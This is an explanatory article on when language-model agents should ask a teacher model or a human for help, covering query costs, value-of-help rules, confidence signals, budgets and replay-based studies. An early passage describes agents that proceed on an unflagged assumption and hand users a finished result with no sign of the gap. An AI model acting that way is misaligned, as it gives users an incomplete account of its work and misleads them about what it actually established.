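# When language-model agents ask a teacher or a human for help: query cost and oversight burden

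## What does it mean for an agent to ask for help, and what does a question cost?

A language-model agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again. When it is unsure how to go on, it can guess, look for more evidence by itself, or ask a teacher, which may be a stronger model, a planning program or a person. Each question or request for help is called a query. A query may raise the agent's chance of success, but it always uses resources such as money, time or somebody's attention.

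In *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), language-model agents have to choose a supplier for a purchase. The agent finds each supplier's current approved quote in a list that also holds drafts, superseded quotes and quotes for other purchases, and it works out the full cost of each offer by the time the goods arrive. It still doesn't know the requirement that the purchase must meet. It can run a search, which returns a packet of six documents, and then has to judge whether they settle the matter. It can also ask a human (a script, in this experiment) who knows the requirement but is not always available. Outside the experiment, an agent could also choose a supplier without knowing the requirement.

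*AgentHabit* (2026), a study of how agents behave on everyday tasks, distinguishes agents that ask and wait, ask but keep working, proceed on an assumption and flag it, or treat the assumption as established. An unflagged assumption is the hardest to catch because the user receives a finished result with no sign of the gap. An agent under-asks when it guesses at information only the teacher has, and over-asks when it requests information it already has or could easily find.

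### Skill, know-how and information

The purchasing agent is short of a fact. Agents get stuck for other reasons too, and the reason decides who can help.

An agent may lack the skill for a step that a stronger model could do. In *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran the small model GPT-4o-mini on simulated household tasks and let the larger GPT-4o take over at difficult steps. An agent may also lack know-how, meaning that it could do the step if someone explained it. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that, while solving a mathematics problem, asks a person to find the error in its argument or suggest a technique, and then finishes the problem itself. The two categories overlap, because a teacher can often fix the same failure by either doing the step or explaining it.

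An agent may also lack information about what the user wants. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Value of Information* that a request to book a flight to London leaves out the budget, the preferred hours and the tolerance for layovers. The agent may infer some of this from the user's past flights, but a more capable model is no better placed than a weak one to know the rest.

Experimenters can distinguish missing information from missing skill by running the same task with every fact supplied. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) ran this test on four leading models of the time. Given full information, they solved 86–91% of database-query tasks and 64–88% of software-engineering tasks within three attempts. When the models had to decide for themselves whether to ask a human, the best one solved 38% and 12% of them, respectively, and a lack of skill cannot explain most of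 that shortfall.

In ordinary use, too, agents often stop for things that only the user can supply. Anthropic had its model Claude sort 500,000 completed turns of its coding agent, Claude Code, by the reason for stopping (*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, 2026). In 35% of turns, the agent stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches. It stopped to get diagnostic information or test results in 21%, a clearer request in 13%, passwords or other access in 12%, and approval in 11%. Approval is permission rather than information, and a stronger model cannot grant it. The count leaves out cases where the agent failed to notice that it was missing something.

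### What one query uses up

When the teacher is a model, the cost of a question is fairly easy to work out. The documentation of Anthropic's *Advisor tool* describes a cheaper model, the executor, which does the task and can consult a stronger one, the advisor. On each call, the advisor reads the whole transcript so far and typically produces 1,400 to 1,800 tokens (the word fragments by which providers charge), of which 400 to 700 are the advice the executor sees. Anthropic bills everything the advisor reads and produces at the advisor's higher rate, and the executor's output pauses during the call. Because the transcript keeps growing, the input for a late query costs more than for an early one. A developer can set a simple query budget by capping the number of calls in a request. Past the cap, the executor receives an error message and continues without advice.

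Asking a person for help causes delay and interrupts them. In the purchasing experiment, the authors set the human's availability at either 1 or 0.25, which made waiting part of the query cost. Answering also takes time and effort, which Dong and colleagues treat as a constant cost per question. This is a simplification, since the same question can be a greater burden when the person is busy or tired. Kiyani and colleagues count how often the agent seeks support and acknowledge that the true cost may differ from case to case.

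Researchers can measure how often an agent asks for help by the average number of queries per task or by the intervention rate, the share of episodes in which the agent consulted the teacher at least once. An agent that asks ten questions in one episode and none in the next nine averages one query per task but has an intervention rate of 10%.

Comparing the costs and benefits of asking for help requires a common unit, and a fraction of a solved task is a convenient one. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar unit. For each step under the expert's control, it subtracts a fraction α of the average reward that the expert earns per step. At α = 1, an agent that hands over the entire task scores roughly zero. Users will disagree about the right α, so the paper scores each agent across a range of values.

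### When a query pays

The basic objective is short. Min and colleagues give an agent 1 for success, 0 for failure and a penalty of r for each call for help. Leaving aside the discounting of later rewards, the agent should maximise

S − r × M,

where S is the probability of success and M the expected number of queries. For a single decision this yields a one-step rule. The value of help is the chance of success with help minus the chance without it, from the same point in the task. The agent should ask when the value of help exceeds the query cost.

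Suppose an agent would succeed with probability 0.6 alone and 0.9 with help. Help then adds 0.3 of a solved task on average, so a query is worth sending if it costs less than that. If a query costs 0.1, asking yields 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, compared with 0.6 for working alone. If it costs 0.4, asking yields 0.5, so the agent does better working alone, even though it will fail four times in ten. If a solved task is worth $20 to the user, the break-even cost of a query is $6.

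The rule depends on how much help would improve the agent's chance of success, not on how doubtful the agent is. An agent with a 0.2 chance alone and 0.25 with help has little reason to ask, even though it has good reason to doubt itself. An answer also has no value if it wouldn't change the agent's choice. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026), a benchmark in which agents must question a person before making a plan, uses an optimisation program to calculate how much worse the plan could be without each hidden fact. It includes controls in which a hidden fact doesn't change the plan, so a question about that fact is wasted.

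The value of a question also depends on the stakes. Dong and colleagues score a correct guess in an animal game at 1 and a correct medical diagnosis at 10, so a 0.3 rise in the chance of being right is worth 0.3 in the game and 3 in the diagnosis. In their general rule, the value of information is the expected utility of the agent's best action after hearing the answer to a question, averaged over the possible answers, minus the expected utility of its best action now. The agent asks the question whose value most exceeds the charge c, and acts if no question's value exceeds c.

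Kiyani and colleagues also derive a threshold, but from a different problem. They minimise the number of requests while limiting how often the agent acts alone in cases where support would have helped, and they prove that the best policy asks whenever the "value of support" is above a cut-off. For tasks with a checkable answer, this value is the probability that the agent is wrong alone and right with support. It does not subtract the cases in which advice spoils a correct answer, so it matches the value of help only if the teacher never misleads the agent.

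The one-step rule also ignores how asking now affects later queries. A question may make later ones unnecessary, or lead the agent into a part of the task where it needs more help. Min and colleagues therefore derive the condition r < Δp/ΔM for asking, where r is the query cost, Δp is the gain in success, and ΔM is the net number of queries added, including the current one. If asking doesn't change the number of later queries, ΔM is 1 and the condition reduces to the one-step rule. If it saves half a query later, ΔM is 0.5, so a gain of 0.3 justifies asking when r is below 0.6.

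Operators often can't put a number on the cost of a query, so they set a query budget instead, which creates the same trade-off. Suppose an agent has two queries to spend on five tasks, where the value of help is 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.02. The best plan is to ask for help on the first two tasks. An agent with no budget would do the same if each query cost between 0.3 and 0.4. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved the general version for classifiers that may decline to answer. Whether each refusal has a fixed cost or the number of refusals is limited, the best strategy has the same form, which is to refuse when the expected loss is above a threshold and, if necessary, randomise exactly at it.

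This makes it possible to find the price by search. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) proposes trying a price, training a classifier with it and halving the search interval each time. Min and colleagues repeat a quick calculation at different values of r until the expected number of calls fits the budget. The equivalence holds for budgets that limit the average number of queries. Under a hard cap within one task, an agent has to save its last query for a moment that may matter more, so the effective price changes as the budget runs down. A budget is still easier to state when, as Franc and colleagues observe of refusals, the two costs are in different units, as are the costs of a wrong purchase and an interrupted colleague.

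### Learners and teachers before language models

Machine learning programs could query teachers well before they could do so in conversation. One early use was in imitation learning, where a program learns to act by copying an expert. If the program errs with probability ε in the situations the expert visits, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps, because one mistake can take it to situations for which it has no examples. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, that is up to 10 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if it kept erring at the original rate. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced a method called DAgger to address this problem. The learner acts, the expert supplies the right action for each situation the learner reached, and the learner trains again on everything collected so far. The expert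 was a human in a racing game and a planning program in Super Mario Bros. DAgger focuses the teaching on situations the learner gets into, but it does not account for the effort of answering, and the expert labels every situation visited.

Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, limited how much advice a teacher could give. Their teacher, a program that had already mastered Pac-Man, watched another program learn the game and could suggest a move up to 1,000 times in total, about half the number of steps in one well-played game. In the simpler Mountain Car task, it could make 100 suggestions. In Pac-Man, the same amount of advice helped more when the teacher saved it for moments when the choice of move mattered greatly, and more still when the teacher also waited until the student was about to choose wrongly. Together, those two conditions approximate the value of help. But the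 teacher decided when to give advice, and Torrey and Taylor hoped to spare the patience of future human students. According to *Learning on a Budget via Teacher Imitation* (2021), later research on advice budgets let the student, or the student and teacher jointly, initiate advice.

In *Learning Through Dialogue Interactions by Asking Questions*, Li, Miller and colleagues (2016) studied a program that answered questions about films and could ask a teacher for help. It could fail because it did not understand the question, could not connect the facts it had, or lacked the fact it needed. When the answer was missing from its database, it was right less than 1% of the time without asking and 88.5% of the time after asking. In a further experiment, the program learned when to ask. It earned +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, minus a cost between 0 and 2 if it had asked, which represented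 the teacher's patience. At a cost of 2, asking cancelled the whole gain from turning a wrong answer into a right one. Learners with gaps in their knowledge always asked when the cost was low and asked less as it rose, while well-informed learners stopped asking at a lower cost. The program could ask at most one question per dialogue, and the experimenters fixed the type of question in advance.

A parallel line of work, learning to defer, deals with single decisions, such as reading a chest X-ray, where a system either predicts or passes the case to an expert. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) train a classifier, which makes predictions, together with a rejector, which decides whether the classifier or the expert handles each case. The training objective counts the classifier's errors on the cases it keeps and the expert's errors, plus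 any fee for consulting the expert, on the cases passed on. Without a fee, the best rule is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier. For example, a classifier that is 90% sure should still defer if the expert would be right 97% of the time.

Earlier work on classifiers that can refuse to classify a case, going back to Chow in 1970, assigned the same fixed penalty to every refusal and did not consider any particular expert. Taking the expert into account changes what the classifier should learn, because a model with limited capacity need not learn the cases that the expert handles well. The expert may also have information that the classifier lacks, for instance because of privacy rules. When a classifier defers to the expert, its part in the case ends, but an agent that asks for help usually uses the answer to continue working.

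All these learners chose from a few fixed options. They could take a suggested move, hand over a case or use the one question the experimenters provided. A language model can write its own question about whatever is missing, read a reply in ordinary prose and use it at the next step without retraining. In the method of Dong and colleagues, the model drafts several questions and assigns probabilities to what the user might want. It then simulates the possible replies to each question, re-estimates the probabilities after each reply and uses the results to calculate which question, if any, is worth asking. The method allows only yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, which keeps the calculation manageable. Every number in the calculation is the model's own estimate, so a model that misjudges what the user might want will also misjudge the value of asking.

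An agent that words its own questions can word them badly. The person in *From Questions to Decisions* answers only questions about a specific object, so an agent that asks in general terms learns nothing. Some systems avoid this problem by not having the agent write a question. An executor that calls Anthropic's advisor decides only when to call. It sends an empty request, and the server attaches the transcript.

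## Is the agent's own uncertainty enough to decide when to ask?

The one-step rule compares the chance of success with help to the chance without it. An agent in the middle of a task knows neither chance, but its output contains signs of how sure it is. The simplest policy uses those signs to estimate the agent's chance of succeeding alone, and asks for help whenever the estimate falls below a threshold. It ignores the chance of success with help. How much that matters depends on how widely the benefit of help varies from one moment to the next.

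### Four ways to measure uncertainty

The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) includes a prompt that tells the model to give only the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that its current response or action is correct. This works with any model, including those whose providers return only text. But models tend to give high, round numbers. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, found that an agent built on the open model Gemma-4-31B gave a confidence of 1.0 at 86% of its steps, so no confidence threshold can distinguish among those steps.

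Token probabilities are a second source of information about an agent's uncertainty. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and a flatter distribution indicates more uncertainty. This is usually measured by entropy, which is zero when one token is certain and rises as the probability spreads over more tokens. Obtaining these probabilities takes almost no extra computation if the provider reveals them, but they mix doubt about wording with doubt about substance. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey by Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), gives the example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". A model may divide its probability among these three phrasings and still be sure of the answer. One way to reduce this problem is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and measure the probability it assigns to the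 word "True".

An experimenter can also run the model several times and use the share of runs that agree as a measure of its confidence. Ten runs take about ten times as much compute as one. Agreement is harder to judge for actions than for answers, because different database queries can return the same result, and a web service can respond differently to the same call.

The last method is to train a predictor on past runs whose outcomes are known. Its input can be the transcript, the token probabilities or the model's internal activations. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) compared predictors that read internal activations with token-level methods on command-line, database and Python tasks. The predictors that read activations gave more reliable confidence estimates in all three model families, but they need labelled runs and access to the model's internals.

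### From a score to a decision

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches the success rate, so that an agent solves 70% of the tasks it scores at 0.7. The usual measure of miscalibration, expected calibration error, groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and success rate, weighting each group by its size. If an agent gives 0.9 to 50 tasks and solves 35, and gives 0.5 to another 50 and solves 25, the gaps are 0.2 and 0, so the error is 0.1. Developers can often correct a miscalibrated score by fitting a curve from stated confidence to observed success. A related technique, conformal prediction, uses past data to build sets of options that contain the right one at a chosen rate.

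A calibrated confidence score can still fail to show which tasks need help. An agent that solves 60% of its tasks and reports 0.6 every time is perfectly calibrated, but it gives the same score to the tasks it fails as to those it solves. AUROC measures how well a score separates successes from failures. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

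Accurate confidence scores for single steps don't necessarily combine into an accurate score for the whole task. Lin and colleagues imagine a two-step task in which both steps succeed if a single coin flip lands heads. A confidence of 0.5 is right for each step, and multiplying the two gives 0.25, but the true chance of finishing is 0.5. If one step needs heads and the other needs tails, the true chance is zero. An agent deciding whether to ask for help therefore needs an estimate for the rest of the task, which it can't get by multiplying its confidence in each step.

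Given such an estimate, the one-step rule gives a fixed threshold if the teacher would succeed with the same probability q wherever the agent asked for help. With a query cost of c, the agent should ask when its own chance of success, p, is below q − c. For example, if q = 0.9 and c = 0.15, the threshold is 0.75. Only p varies, so a good estimate of p is enough to decide when to ask.

### Two systems that ask when confidence is low

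*WhatWhen2Ask* (Thirumalai, 2025) tested confidence-driven queries in HomeGrid, a simulated household. The agent's planner is a small neural network that learned by trial and error to estimate the long-run reward of each action. When its confidence is low and outside guidance is likely to improve performance, it queries an open model, BLIP-2, and can then query the stronger GPT-4o. Success rose from 38% for the planner alone to 54%, with queries in fewer than 6% of steps. The intervention rate, which counts episodes, could be much higher. The result shows that a few well-placed queries can raise success substantially. It is weaker evidence that confidence alone is enough to decide when to ask, because the system also considers whether help is likely to be useful and filters the hints it receives, and Thirumalai found that the filtering contributed to the gain.

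Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, derives the threshold instead of tuning it. A junior model writes an answer, and a senior model can take over at any point. The junior's estimated chance of success starts at its average for such tasks. Bayes' rule then updates the estimate after each token, using a signal such as entropy. It multiplies the odds of success by the signal's frequency in successful runs divided by its frequency in failed runs. For example, a chance of 0.6 means odds of 1.5 to 1. A signal twice as common in failed runs halves the odds to 0.75 to 1, a chance of 0.43. These ratios come from past runs because low entropy alone doesn't prove that an answer is right.

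The junior hands over when its estimated chance falls below

q − γ/L + (T − t)κ/L,

where q is the senior's chance of being right, γ the cost of handing over, L the cost of a wrong answer, κ the cost of one more junior step and T − t the number of steps left. This is the q − c rule plus the saving from not finishing the junior's draft. The formula compares handing over now with finishing alone. It ignores the option of generating a few more tokens and deciding then, so Shaikh also computes the best policy with that option included, working backwards from the last step.

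Shaikh first simulated 40,000 queries, with a junior that was right 60% of the time and a senior that was right 90% of the time. The formula's threshold starts at 0.83, above the junior's initial 0.6, and 62% of queries went to the senior at the first token. Overall, 68% of queries were handed over, and accuracy was 93.4%. The policy that allows for waiting reached 96.0% accuracy and handed over only 40%. The simulation tests the mathematics under its own assumptions, including that the senior is as good on hard queries as on easy ones, so these results are not evidence about real models. The simulation is more useful as a warning about confident mistakes. When Shaikh gave 30% of the failing cases the signals of successful ones, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the junior asked for help in 37% of cases instead of 47%.

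The test on real models was smaller, a single run on 257 programming tasks with Qwen2.5-Coder's 1.5-billion-parameter model as the junior and its 7-billion-parameter model as the senior. A fixed threshold replaced the optimal policy, and a simple statistical fit to running averages of three token signals replaced the Bayesian update. At a threshold of 0.5, the junior handed over 37% of tasks, on average 29% of the way through its draft, and accuracy rose from 62.3% to 74.7%. The two models together generated 2% fewer tokens than the junior alone, because abandoning drafts saved slightly more tokens than the senior's answers added. This comparison somewhat overstates the savings, since it counts tokens from both models equally even though the larger model uses more compute per token. Letting the junior finish every draft and then handing over the least confident ones took 1.41 times the junior's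 tokens to reach the same accuracy.

The confidence estimate's AUROC rose from 0.51 at the start of the draft, barely better than chance, to 0.76 at the end. Asking early saves the most work, but the agent has the least information for deciding whether to ask. In long tasks, this lack of information can outweigh the savings. *Last Step Matters* (2026) compared agents that paused to reflect when their stated confidence dropped with agents that finished, checked their final confidence and started again if it was low. Restarting worked better for both models on all three benchmarks.

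Shaikh's counts also show a limit that better confidence estimates would not remove. The junior failed 97 tasks, and the senior solved only 54 of those. A perfect predictor of the junior's failures would send all 97 to the senior, and 43 of those queries would not lead to a solution.

### Equal risk, unequal benefit

In the two earlier cases, help raises the chance of success from 0.2 to 0.25 and from 0.6 to 0.9, and the query cost is 0.1. An agent that asks when its confidence is below 0.5 will ask in the first case, where the gain is smaller than the query cost, but not in the second, where the gain is larger. Raising the threshold above 0.6 makes the agent ask in both cases. No confidence threshold makes it ask only in the second, even if both confidence estimates are exactly right.

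*Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes two states with the same 82% risk of failure. A stronger helper can rescue the task in one, but nobody can in the other. Better calibration doesn't separate them. Standard recalibration changes the scores but keeps their order, so an agent that can choose its threshold freely has the same possible policies as before. In the paper's data, recalibration cut the error of the agent's stated confidence from 0.463 to 0.006 but did not improve the decisions based on that confidence.

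Ordinary logs can't be used to measure how much this matters, because they record only the outcome of the action the agent took. Zhang and colleagues ran two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. They then replayed the agent's steps up to chosen points in the runs, checked that each replay matched the original, and tried every available action from there. The agent could continue, an expert planning program could take over, or the run could stop. Success scored 1, failure −1 and stopping 0, with 0.05 subtracted for using the expert and 0.01 for each step. A policy's regret is the score of the best action minus the score of the action it chose, averaged over these points.

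The central comparison kept the 26 input features, the learning method and the procedure for setting thresholds the same, and changed only the predictor's training target. Regret was 0.51 when the predictor was trained on whether the agent would fail, and 0.09 when it was trained on the utility of calling the expert. Training on the utility of continuing, a more detailed label for the agent's own prospects, reduced regret only to 0.45, so the gain came from information about the expert. Among states with a predicted failure risk above 0.7, calling the expert was best in 46% and quitting was best in 48%, and the two kinds of state were mixed together along the whole risk scale. Both kinds have the same failure label but can be distinguished by the expert's result.

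Some of that gain comes from knowing when to quit rather than when to ask. The result also depends on a capable expert. When the expert stopped after two or three steps, predicting the expert's utility did no better on average than predicting failure. Only a pair of predictions, one for continuing and one for calling the expert, still gave an improvement. This is expected under the one-step rule, which needs both numbers.

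The advantage held in live runs with a real model as the helper. On 300 new ALFWorld tasks, GPT-5.4 took over any task that the agent handed to it. The controller trained on the outcomes of intervening handed over 35% of episodes and succeeded in 45%, while the one that reacted to failure risk handed over 48% and succeeded in 37%. Handing over every episode at the start led to success in 40%. But when a failure subtracted as much from the score as a success added, the better controller scored only 0.03 above quitting at the first step.

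The gains were small on two reasoning benchmarks. Regret fell from 0.423 to 0.394 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 0.436 to 0.417 on HotpotQA, where questions require facts from several documents. The HotpotQA difference could be due to chance. The "help" here was the same model working out its answer again with a tool, and timing weak help well brings little benefit. A test of this explanation replaced the second attempt with the correct answer. The better controller's advantage then grew from 0.028 to 0.127 on GSM8K, which fits the explanation, but only from 0.043 to 0.052 on HotpotQA, where the failure score probably already contained most of the information needed for the decision.

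Li and colleagues extended the replay method to every step of 1,864 runs, producing about 82,000 continuations. They tried four kinds of correction, including a next action written by a stronger model, and recorded 14 uncertainty signals. On AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated apps, the signals together identified failing runs with an AUROC of up to 0.73, but they were poor at locating the step where a correction would help. For one kind of correction, the best signal's ranking of steps in a failed run typically had a correlation of only 0.15 with the ranking by measured benefit. The first error was also a poor guide to where to intervene, since it tended to fall in the last third of a run that could be saved, while the most useful corrections came in the middle.

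When a monitor reviewed completed runs, training it on failure labels raised task completion from 69.0% to 69.3%, while training it on measured outcomes raised it to 73.4%. The gap was much narrower when the monitor had to act during the run, with 72.5% for failure labels and 73.6% for measured outcomes. The correction in these trials was advice from the agent's own model with a note of common failures, so the numbers may differ for a stronger teacher.

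### When help does harm

Help can also turn a success into a failure, a risk the examples so far don't consider. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small critic model to predict whether an agent's run would fail, and it reached an AUROC of 0.94. When the predicted risk exceeded 0.6, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again or added a warning to its context. On HotpotQA, the agent based on Qwen-3-8B answered 57.0% of questions correctly without the critic and between 49.7% and 54.7% with it, depending on the version. Another model, MiniMax-M2.1, dropped from 64.0% to below 40%.

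To find out whether the critic's timing was to blame, the authors compared it with cruder rules for undoing the Qwen agent's actions:

| When the system intervened | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Never | 57.0% |
| At a random 20% of steps | 48.3% |
| At a random 50% of steps | 41.7% |
| As often as the critic, without its predictions | 49.0% |
| Only after step 5 | 53.0% |
| When the critic's predicted risk exceeded 0.6 | 51.0% |
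| When the critic's predicted risk exceeded 0.7 | 54.0% |

Every intervention rule did worse than leaving the agent alone. Intervening with an accurate critic scored about two points higher than intervening at the same rate without it, and a rule that waited did about as well as the critic at its best threshold. The benchmark had 100 questions, so gaps of two or three points mean little, and the 0.6 setting averaged 54.7% in the main experiment. All the lost answers came from interventions in the first two steps, on questions the agent would have got right immediately. After having one action undone, the agent often dropped a correct answer and changed its approach, which triggered further interventions.

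The authors reduce this to a short formula. Let p be the share of tasks the agent fails alone, r the share of those failures that intervention turns into successes, and d the share of successes that it spoils. The change in the success rate is

p × r − (1 − p) × d,

which is positive only if p exceeds d/(r + d). This is the value of help averaged over tasks, with rescue and damage counted separately. In a pilot of 50 ALFWorld tasks, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so intervention could pay only for an agent that failed more than 82% of the time. The agent failed 89%, and on the full set of 202 tasks its success did rise, from 5.8% to 8.6%.

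These interventions gave the agent only an alarm or a second try, not new knowledge, so the result doesn't carry over directly to querying a capable teacher. In Shaikh's coding experiment, the senior model solved 54 of the 97 tasks that the junior model failed and, going by the reported success rates, failed about 6 of the 160 that the junior solved. By the same formula, the break-even failure rate is about 6%, before counting any fee. Poorly timed queries to a teacher like that mostly waste money, whereas with a disruptive teacher they make the agent fail tasks it would have solved, and predicting failure more accurately does little to prevent this.

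### When a threshold is enough

A confidence threshold works when help adds most in the states where the agent is least sure. The clearest case is a teacher that is nearly always right. In the variant of GSM8K and HotpotQA where help always supplied the correct answer, the penalty was 0.5 for a wrong answer and 0.1 for asking for help, so the best rule depended only on the risk of failure and was to ask whenever that risk exceeded 1 in 15. A user stating their own preference is close to this case, provided that the agent's confidence drops when the preference is missing. An agent that silently assumes a preference may still rate its confidence as high.

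A confidence threshold is also enough when the alternative to answering has a fixed value. *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026) studies agents that query medical databases and may withhold a doubtful answer. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses λ and withholding scores 0, the agent should answer when its chance of being right is at least λ/(1 + λ), or 0.8 when λ = 4. The paper has no such formula for when to give up partway through a run, and sets that rule by experiment.

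A model left to apply a threshold may not follow it, even where the threshold is the right rule. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) let seven models consult an expert for a penalty. All seven still asked when doing so guaranteed a lower score, and at the highest waiting cost they did so in 20.8% to 94.1% of cases. An operator can enforce the threshold in code outside the model, or make the model weigh the cost explicitly, as Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) did in *Calibrate-Then-Act* for choices such as whether to test code before submitting it.

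When the benefit of help varies widely, the operator has to estimate it. A pilot that runs the same tasks with and without help can show whether help is worthwhile on average. Replaying runs and trying the alternatives shows where help is worthwhile. This takes about twice the running time of collecting the agent's own outcomes, although in one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments a well-chosen quarter of the extra trials kept 92% of the gain. Dong and colleagues' method for deciding when to question a user needs no tuned threshold. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives across four kinds of task, by up to 1.36 utility points where questions carried a high penalty.

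## How can an agent spend a limited number of questions well?

When queries are limited, an agent that uses one now can't use it later, when it might help more. The answer can also change which difficulties the agent faces next, by leading it to a different room, document or line of argument. Deciding when to ask is therefore a sequential problem, in which the value of each choice depends on the choices that follow.

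Suppose an agent has to fetch a toy from a house and may send one query. It first has to choose a room to search and later has to choose among several similar toys. Without help, its chance of final success is 0.5 at both points. Help with the room raises this to 0.6, and help with the toy raises it to 0.8. The agent should save its query for the toy, because help there adds 0.3 to its chance of success, compared with 0.1 for the room.

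A confidence threshold can't produce this plan because the agent is equally unsure at both points, so any threshold that would trigger a query about the toy triggers one about the room first. The one-step rule also fails if it counts only the direct cost of a query. At a cost of 0.05, the agent uses its query on the room.

If the agent has only a one-in-five chance of reaching the person who knows about the toys later, saving the query is worth 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 on average, so the agent should ask about the room instead. The two plans are equally good when the chance of reaching that person is one in three.

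Planners usually solve such problems by working backwards from the end of the task and treating the number of queries left as part of the agent's situation. *One Policy, Any Budget* (2026) tracks the remaining budget in this way for web searches, each of which uses one unit. In the toy example, the agent arrives at the choice of toy with a 0.8 chance of success if it still has its query and 0.5 if it doesn't. Saving the query therefore adds 0.3 to the chance of success, a value economists call a shadow price. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a general framework for agents that may approach a user unasked, applies the same reasoning to the choice between asking and staying silent. It counts the option to step in later as part of the value of silence, and the answer's effect on later decisions as part of the value of asking.

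### When planning ahead pays

Planning ahead takes extra work, and it helps only when the agent has too few queries for all the moments when it could use one. Di, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Check External State?*, studied a similar problem in which the agent checks the state of the world instead of asking a teacher. For example, the agent may be told to release an order once the inspection status changes to "passed", and each check of the supplier's portal uses part of a fixed allowance.

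With a moderate allowance, a simple model that predicted only whether a check would improve the current decision was enough. It kept at least 99.9% of the quality of unlimited checking with 42–54% fewer checks. Looking ahead helped when checks were very scarce, with the tightest allowance being 10 checks over a simulated week in which about 209 were possible. For such cases, a second model was trained to imitate the best schedules, which were computed with the whole week in view, using only what an agent would know at the time. It scored 1.92 to 2.58 points out of 100 above the best hand-designed timetable, and it could match that timetable's score with 16–33% fewer checks.

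These gains are modest, and they come from a benchmark that fixes the timing of events in advance, so a check never affects later events. A teacher's help usually does affect what happens next, which makes planning harder and more important.

### Putting a price on help

Min and colleagues developed a method for this harder case. Their agent follows instructions in a simulated house, going from room to room to look for objects that a person may have moved. In the main experiments, the agent is a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, and a better-trained version of the same model helps by choosing the next step.

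The method starts with a process reward model, which estimates the chance of success from any point in a task. This is another small Llama model, fine-tuned on situations from the agent's runs, each labelled with whether the run succeeded. The estimates were accurate enough to use for deciding when an agent should give up. On the harder tasks, they predicted with 90% accuracy whether GPT-4o-mini would succeed.

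The estimates were much less useful for deciding at which steps to ask for help. When the estimate falls below a threshold, the helper takes a step and the estimate rises, so the agent gets control back before it has left the difficult part of the task. The estimate soon falls again and triggers another call, and this cycle can repeat, wasting calls. With GPT-4o taking over from GPT-4o-mini at the steps rated hardest, 30% of tasks succeeded at 0.9 calls per task. With calls at random steps, 48% succeeded at 1.2 calls per task.

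However, one difficulty threshold did better than random timing when the help was a short search over possible actions. It reached 50% with 2.5 calls, while random timing reached 32.5% with 3.9. Given these mixed results, a difficulty threshold is an unreliable way to decide when to use a limited number of calls.

Min and colleagues still needed to estimate which situations help leads to. They ran the agent on 1,000 training tasks and called for help at random, with seven different probabilities of help per step, from 0 to 1. They ran each task three times at each probability, then counted how often each situation led to each possible next situation, with and without help.

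With these counts, a program can apply the basic objective, S − r × M, to every situation in the table, where S is success and M is the number of calls from that point on. If the agent asks now, M is 1 plus the average M of the situations that help leads to. If it continues alone, M is the average M of the situations it would reach by itself. As before, asking is the better choice when the extra success exceeds r times the extra calls. A choice in one situation changes M in the situations that lead to it, so the program repeats the calculation until the choices stop changing.

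The same program then searches for the per-call penalty r that fits the budget, raising r when the expected number of calls is too high and lowering it when the number is too low. Each attempt takes minutes and needs no new runs, so the same data can be used for every budget.

The paper's formula for extra calls has a problem because it multiplies each expected number of calls by the corresponding chance of success before subtracting, and the split into S and M doesn't produce that factor. Suppose help raises the chance of success from 0.1 to 0.2 and the expected number of calls from 0.5 to 1.5. The extra success is 0.1 for one extra call, so help is worthwhile only if r is below 0.1. The paper's formula gives 0.2 × 1.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.25 extra calls, which makes help appear worthwhile at any r below 0.4. The formula underestimates the extra calls where success is unlikely, so the resulting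 policy may not be the best one for a given r. The search over r still controls the total number of calls, and the experiments test the policy that was actually obtained.

The table covers only situations that came up in the recorded runs. In the last stage, the authors fine-tune a language model to imitate the table's decisions and use it to decide when to call for help in new tasks. The model does best when trained on every situation in the table, including those a good plan would avoid. The authors tested this on training tasks where the plan ran into situations missing from the table. With the middle penalty per call, a model trained only on situations along the planned path solved 29% of these tasks and made 3.35 calls per task, while one trained on all the recorded situations solved 49% and made 0.78 calls per task.

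### Nearly full performance from one call

The harder tasks in the experiment involve ambiguous hints and objects that may move. The table compares the trained policy at three prices with simpler ways of timing help:

| When the agent got help | Success | Calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 30.0% | 0 |
| At a random 10% of steps | 47.5% | 1.1 |
| At a random 30% of steps | 50.0% | 2.9 |
| Difficulty threshold set for 10% of steps | 42.5% | 1.0 |
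| Difficulty threshold set for 30% of steps | 42.5% | 1.8 |
| Trained policy, high price | 47.5% | 0.4 |
| Trained policy, middle price | 62.5% | 1.0 |
| Trained policy, low price | 60.0% | 2.2 |
| At every step | 67.5% | 7.8 |

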